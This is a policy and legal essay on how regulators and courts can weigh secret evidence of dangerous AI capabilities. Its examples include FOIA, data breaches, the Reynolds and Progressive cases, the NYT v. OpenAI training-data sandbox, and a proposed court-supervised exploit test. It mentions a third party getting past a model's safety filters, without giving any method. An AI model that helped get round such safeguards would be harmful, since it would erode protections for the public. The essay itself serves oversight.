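The report was fairly good evidence that the safeguards could fail but, if Anthropic's comparison is right, much weaker evidence of serious danger. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that Amazon's method had only got requests within that margin past the filters.

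The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted them for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

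The public learned little about why the government had changed its mind. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026) describes his explanation as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Readers could not tell from either phrase how dangerous the model had been.

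The episode left users with a new filter that blocks more harmless coding requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of censored answers to basic biology questions.

The order also shut out the people who could have checked the government's claim. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the ban on all foreign nationals excluded its British staff and would have excluded foreign experts at American testing firms. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, American researchers outside the company couldn't repeat Amazon's test on Fable 5 either. When the government began to relax the order, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

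A similar order could conflict with European law. If the Commission demanded access to a model while the US government forbade it, the developer would have to break one law or persuade one side to back down. American officials could reduce the problem by exempting named foreign testers from any future order.

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score a bypass. The draft bases the score on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily someone could find it. A government could publish these scores without revealing how the bypass works. Such scores would at least have shown whether the government disagreed with Anthropic about how much ability the bypass added or about something else.

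### Public-records requests

If a US federal regulator collects hazardous content, anyone can request those records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The regulator must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and no exemption covers information simply because it is dangerous.

In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the Navy could not use the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps showing how far an explosion would reach at a weapons depot in Washington State. The Court acknowledged the security concerns but found that the maps did not concern personnel matters. It suggested that the Navy could classify such information, try the exemption for law enforcement records or ask Congress for a new exemption.

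An agency holding a developer's exploits would probably withhold them under the exemption for confidential business information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made that exemption easier to use. A company's information qualifies if the company normally keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. That should protect most of what a developer hands over. But it leaves much the same gap as the EU's rules on confidentiality rings, because a university biologist who submits a virus protocol has no commercial interest to protect.

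The agency could classify the protocol on national security grounds, but then only experts with security clearances could read it. A better solution is a law that specifically exempts such documents from disclosure. Under California's SB 53, the state's public-records law does not cover developers' incident reports or their summaries of risk from internal use. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information if its release is likely to endanger someone's health or safety, although officials must weigh this against the public interest in disclosure. EU institutions can withhold documents if releasing them would undermine public security.

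Agencies can also avoid keeping their own copies of a developer's records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA didn't cover the raw data of a government-funded diabetes study, because the agency had never obtained the data from the researchers. A regulator that reads transcripts on the developer's computers and takes away only its findings should therefore have much less to release. But it then depends on the developer to preserve the transcripts.

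### Break-ins

Exempting information from public-records requests doesn't protect it from theft. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect themselves. The intruder got in through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access product and installed a program that allowed further access over two days.

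CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, and it said the files were encrypted. But it couldn't rule out unauthorised access, so in June 2024 it warned the plants and advised people with accounts to change any reused passwords. CISA advises the rest of the federal government on this kind of attack, and days before the break-in it had ordered other agencies to protect against flaws in the same Ivanti product.

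In late 2020, hackers stole documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. Someone who broke into a store of hazard evidence could similarly release a doctored test report, or could use a stolen exploit. Publishing a hash of each report in advance would let others detect a doctored copy, but it would not stop a thief from using an exploit.

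Regulators can limit the damage from a breach by collecting less information and deleting it sooner. Congress let the chemical security programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, so CISA could no longer require plants to submit information. CISA's system still held the old submissions when an intruder got in six months later.

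## How courts weigh evidence that cannot be published

A regulator can test a model in private and act on what it finds, but a court normally has to let both sides see and challenge the evidence. Suppose a customer sues a developer for withholding a model, and the developer defends itself with exploits that only the judge may see. This secrecy is unfair to the customer, and it also makes the court more likely to reach the wrong answer, because the customer can't object that the exploits worked only in a weakened test set-up or that a free model could have written them. Critics made both kinds of objection about Mythos Preview, and they could do so only because Anthropic had published some details.

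### What an American judge can order

The mildest tool is a protective order, which limits what each side may do with the material it receives from the other. The federal rules allow one for trade secrets and for "other confidential research", which should cover a virus protocol even if the protocol isn't a trade secret. A judge can punish anyone who violates the order, but that doesn't make a leaked exploit secret again.

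A stricter order lets only outside lawyers and named experts see the material, much like the European Commission's confidentiality ring. Software companies often show their source code to opponents this way, on a computer with no internet connection in a supervised room. This excludes the client's own engineers, who may be the most likely to spot a mistake, and the client has to decide whether to settle without knowing what its lawyers know.

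Each side's experts tend to support the side that pays them, and few judges can tell which one is right about a browser exploit. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the court appoint its own expert. The expert must tell both sides what they found, and either side can question them under oath. For a hazard claim, another advantage is that only one expert handles the dangerous material. But a single expert's blind spots are harder to notice, so both sides should be able to suggest tests.

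A judge can also appoint a special master, often a retired judge, to run part of the case. During an inspection of a model, the two sides could argue every day about which files the testers may open, and a special master can settle these disputes quickly. Either side can still take its objections to the judge.

In camera review means that the judge reads the material privately. This works well for narrow questions, such as whether a blacked-out passage really describes an exploit, but badly for deciding whether the exploit would work, because most judges couldn't tell and the excluded party isn't there to help them.

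In US criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors offer the defendant a summary in place of classified evidence, or a written admission of the facts the evidence would prove. The judge can accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence. If no substitute meets that standard and the government still won't disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge.

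The Act doesn't apply to civil lawsuits, but the two sides could agree to something similar. For many purposes, a sworn admission that a model produced sixty working exploits in two hundred attempts is as useful as the exploits themselves, but it doesn't help a party that doubts whether the exploits worked.

All these arrangements are easier to maintain before a trial than during one. The American public has a presumptive right to attend trials and to read the evidence behind a judgment, so a judge needs stronger reasons to close the courtroom than to restrict the pretrial exchange of documents.

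### Opinions without the underlying facts

An expert can keep some hazardous content out of the courtroom by testifying only to a conclusion. Rule 705 lets experts give an opinion and the reasons for it without first describing the underlying facts or data. For example, a witness could say that GPT-6 Astra broke into a fully protected browser but not name the browser, whose identity OpenAI has kept secret.

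Rule 705 lets an expert postpone giving the facts behind an opinion, but not refuse to give them. The other side can ask for them in cross-examination, and in a federal civil case it will normally already have a written report listing what the expert considered. A protective order can keep that report from the public, but the opposing lawyers and experts would still see it.

The judge also has to decide whether to admit an expert's opinion. Under Rule 702, the party offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied. If a developer's engineer testified that an attack worked but could not say what it worked on, the testimony would probably fail that test. It would have a better chance if an expert for the other side had watched the same attack under a protective order.

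### The accident report in *Reynolds*

The leading American case on secret evidence shows what can go wrong when no judge looks at it. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that the plane had been on a secret mission and that disclosure would seriously hamper national security.

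The trial judge told the government to let him read the report in private. When it declined, he treated the government's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed, but in 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three, without reading the report.

In *U.S. v. Reynolds*, Vinson (1953) wrote that judges could not leave decisions about evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But a judge who saw a "reasonable danger" that a document would expose military secrets should not insist on reading it, even alone. How far the judge should probe the government's claim of secrecy depended on how much the other side needed the document. The Court thought the widows who had sued had little need for it because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members. The widows later settled for $170,000.

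In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers discovered online that the government had declassified the report. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentioned secret electronic gear without detail and otherwise described the negligence behind the crash. Law professor Jonathan Turley told WNYC Studios that the report concluded the aircraft was "not considered to have been safe for flight".

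People still dispute whether the report contained secrets. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher (2008) told a Senate committee that the report contained none and that the government had misled the Supreme Court. Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Library of Congress, had already written a book critical of the case.

The families went back to court alleging fraud and lost. In *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) held that the Air Force's statement could reasonably be read as claiming secrecy over the workings of the B-29 itself. According to the Department of Justice's brief in that dispute, also titled *Herring v. United States*, the trial court had found that details of the plane's faults and their remedies could have helped an enemy.

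The appeals court decided only that the officials' sworn statements could be read as truthful, not that the report had to stay secret. It mentioned three details that might have been sensitive: the squadron's name, the need for a plane that could drop bombs, and the need for one that could fly at 20,000 feet. Fisher replies that a judge could easily have blacked these out, and that newspapers had reported the altitude and the bombs the day after the crash.

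Even if the officials were honest, Fisher is right about the procedure. The Supreme Court guessed from the nature of the flight that the report would discuss the secret equipment, but the report barely mentioned it. A judge who had read the report could probably have given the widows most of it. A court could make the same mistake with a hazard claim by assuming that a hacking model's test records are all dangerous, when many are only counts of successes and failures.

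Vinson wrote that this privilege belongs to the government and that no private party can claim it, so a developer can't use it. The government can, however, intervene in a case between other parties and claim it. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* describes a dispute in which it did so, which reached the Supreme Court in 2022. Justice Gorsuch, who dissented, counted 16 uses of the privilege between 1961 and 1980 and 49 between 2002 and 2021. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Zubaydah*, he thought the Court should at least have examined the material in camera.

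If a developer defied an order to produce evidence and had no help from the government, the judge could treat the disputed facts as proven against the developer. The Air Force was in the same position before its case reached the Supreme Court.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, a judge examined the dangerous material. *The Progressive* had sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department concluded that much of it was Restricted Data. When the magazine insisted on publishing, the government asked a court to stop it.

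In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), both sides filed sworn statements from distinguished scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe stated for the government that the public literature did not contain the article's design concepts. Judge Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but decided that this would "merely proliferate the opinions of experts". After reading the statements himself, he concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not publicly available.

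Much of the judge's reasoning was about uplift. He wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would also need a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first successful American one, which is reasonable evidence that building one was hard.

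In weighing the consequences, the judge relied on what he called the "disparity of risk": wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious but reversible harm, while wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war.

This argument makes the evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose a judge considers wrongful publication a thousand times worse than a wrongful ban. The ban then does less expected harm whenever the government has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Few experts could honestly promise that the chance was lower. A developer could use the same reasoning to justify withholding almost any model.

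Warren offered the two sides a last alternative, a panel of five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. When they did not agree to it, he banned the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

Secrecy made it hard for the magazine to defend itself. The government censored many of the briefs and affidavits, and Warren issued one opinion that the defendants never got to read, according to EBSCO. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, complained to MPR (1979) that he couldn't confirm or deny material that other people had published.

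In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. The government had declassified two reports by mistake, and they had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed the article's three main concepts. In his second opinion that year, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Warren wrote that a mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the public domain. He added that he could not tell whether foreign agents had seen them.

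That rule is wrong for measuring uplift, which depends on what people can get hold of, though it may be right for classified documents. The government's one good answer was that it had taken the reports off the shelves, so the next person to look would not find them.

The government dropped the case once other newspapers published the secret, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The case is a weak precedent because no higher court ruled on it, but it is still a useful warning. Like Google's announcement about its quantum circuits, the lawsuit prompted people to look for the secret, and they could tell from the government's objections that the article was broadly right.

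The American government withdrew its order against Fable 5 after 18 days, so it never had to prove to a judge that the model was dangerous. The best recent example of a court supervising an inspection inside an AI company comes from a copyright case.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that OpenAI had used its articles to train models without permission. The Times and other newspapers needed to search OpenAI's training data, which the company keeps secret. In October 2024 the two sides agreed on a protocol for searching the data in a tightly controlled environment that the court called a "sandbox".

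OpenAI provided two virtual machines (separate computers simulated in software), where the newspapers' lawyers and experts ran their searches. A court could use a similar arrangement for hazardous content, since the data stays with its owner and the people searching it take away only their findings.

The inspection went badly. Within weeks, the newspapers complained that technical problems made it impossible to search efficiently. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested.

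An innocent explanation is plausible, but the arrangement was fragile because one side's engineers controlled the machine that held the other side's work. If a neutral custodian had received a copy each day, no more than about a day's work would have been lost.

The newspapers also wanted records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all the output records it would otherwise delete, even those that users or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI told the court it was "unequivocally false" that it had deleted data because of the lawsuit. The cause of the deletions is blacked out in the public copy of that filing, so outsiders can't judge the denial.

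The newspapers then obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, chosen at random and stripped of identifying details. OpenAI objected, calling the request an "invasion of user privacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A court could ask for a similar random sample from a developer's hazard tests.

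In July 2026, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asked the court to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of output logs, and to make the company pay for some of the time that the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent in the sandbox. These are one side's allegations. The judge can let jurors assume that the lost records would have hurt OpenAI only if there is proof that the company meant to keep them from its opponents. That is hard to prove when the records are gone, so a judge who wants a developer's test records should order the developer on the first day to preserve them.

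OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after the company pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. Such episodes strengthen the case for a court-appointed expert.

### Special advocates and the essence of the case

British courts give a party who can't see secret evidence a second lawyer, called a special advocate. The advocate has a security clearance, reads the evidence and argues on that party's behalf. After reading it, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with the party.

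The Justice and Security Act 2013 allows this procedure in ordinary civil cases if disclosure would damage national security. Any party can apply for it, so a developer with a virus protocol could ask the court to use it. In the United States, the developer would need the government to claim the privilege.

The main weakness of this procedure for hazard claims is that a special advocate is a lawyer, and probably no better than the judge at recognising a flawed test of an AI model. Special advocates have also complained that in practice they can't call their own experts. A court using this procedure to assess claims about a model would need to security-clear an independent expert as well as the lawyer.

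British judges have set a minimum for what the excluded party must know. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that terrorism suspects placed under strict controls because of secret evidence must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian citizenship for security reasons that it would not fully reveal. The court held that Britain had to tell him at least the essence of the grounds against him, although it could keep the evidence behind them secret.

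*Kadi II*, from the same year, concerned a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the United Nations listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The Court of Justice held that the authorities had to support at least one of their reasons with evidence, and that they had not done so. Judges may look at evidence that the listed person hasn't seen, but they must then consider whether his inability to respond makes that evidence less convincing.

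This approach suits hazard claims well. A developer can give the essence of a claim, such as "The model breaks into fully updated browsers in three attempts out of ten, and no public model can", without helping an attacker. The discount in *Kadi II* also makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. If no opponent has examined a piece of evidence, a false claim is more likely to produce it, so its ratio is closer to one.

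Both EU cases were about the state acting against an individual. A company suing another company might get less protection, but it would still have a right to a fair hearing.

### An order a judge could make

Suppose a security firm pays in advance for a year's access to a developer's next model. The developer finishes the model but refuses to supply it, saying it is too good at breaking into computers. The contract lets the developer withhold a model that poses "a serious risk of harm". The firm suspects that the developer just wants to sell the same security service itself, and sues in a US federal court.

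The developer is relying on an exception in the contract, so it would normally have to prove that the danger is more likely than not. The judge could make this order:

1. The developer states on oath what the model can do, how many attempts and successes it recorded, how it set up the tests, which other tools it used for comparison and what harm it expects. It does not hand over any exploits.
2. Within a week, it gives the court hashes of the model, the filters and every test record, and it stops deleting records.
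3. The court appoints an expert under Rule 706 from names that both sides suggest, and a special master to settle disputes during the test. Candidates must disclose any recent work for either side.
4. The expert draws up a long list of real flaws that maintainers fixed after the model's training ended. The special master picks 200 at random once the developer has filed its hashes.
5. The expert runs the safeguards-off version on the developer's servers, and runs the best public models with the same tools and budget. The special master receives an encrypted copy of the records every day.
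6. Each side's outside expert can propose prompts and tools, and can read the transcripts in a supervised room under a protective order. Nobody takes an exploit away.
7. The expert publishes the counts and a description of the test, and files the rest under seal. The judge reads sealed passages in camera only if the two sides disagree about whether they are dangerous.
8. If the developer refuses to take part, the judge treats it as proven that the exception doesn't apply.

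Suppose the withheld model exploits 60 of the 200 flaws and the best public model exploits 12. The success rates would be 30% and 6%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 24% to 37% and 3% to 10%. These results would be very good evidence that the withheld model can exploit such flaws and does so fairly reliably, and good evidence that it improves on tools anyone can use. If the models had instead exploited 14 and 12 flaws, the firm could use the same report to show that the developer had exaggerated.

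The test is weaker evidence of whether the model can find new flaws, because the expert tells it where to look. To test that ability, the judge could also have the model search some current software, with any findings going straight to the maintainers.

The test wouldn't show how much damage would follow. To show that, the developer could call ordinary witnesses to testify about how many organisations run the kinds of software involved and how quickly they install fixes. None of that evidence is hazardous, so the firm could challenge it in open court.

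Judges don't calculate with odds, but the arithmetic shows roughly how strong the evidence must be. A judge who starts 30% confident that the exception applies needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of more than 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3, to become more than 50% confident. A fivefold lead on flaws that the developer couldn't choose provides much of that strength, if the witnesses on damage are credible.

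A claim about biological weapons would be much harder to prove. The expert would have to rely on harmless substitute tasks and on trials with people, and a developer with an honest claim might well fail to show that the danger was more than 50% likely. If the developer lost, the judge could order it to compensate the firm instead of supplying the model. Then, if the judge was wrong to doubt the danger, the developer would lose money but would not have to hand over the model.
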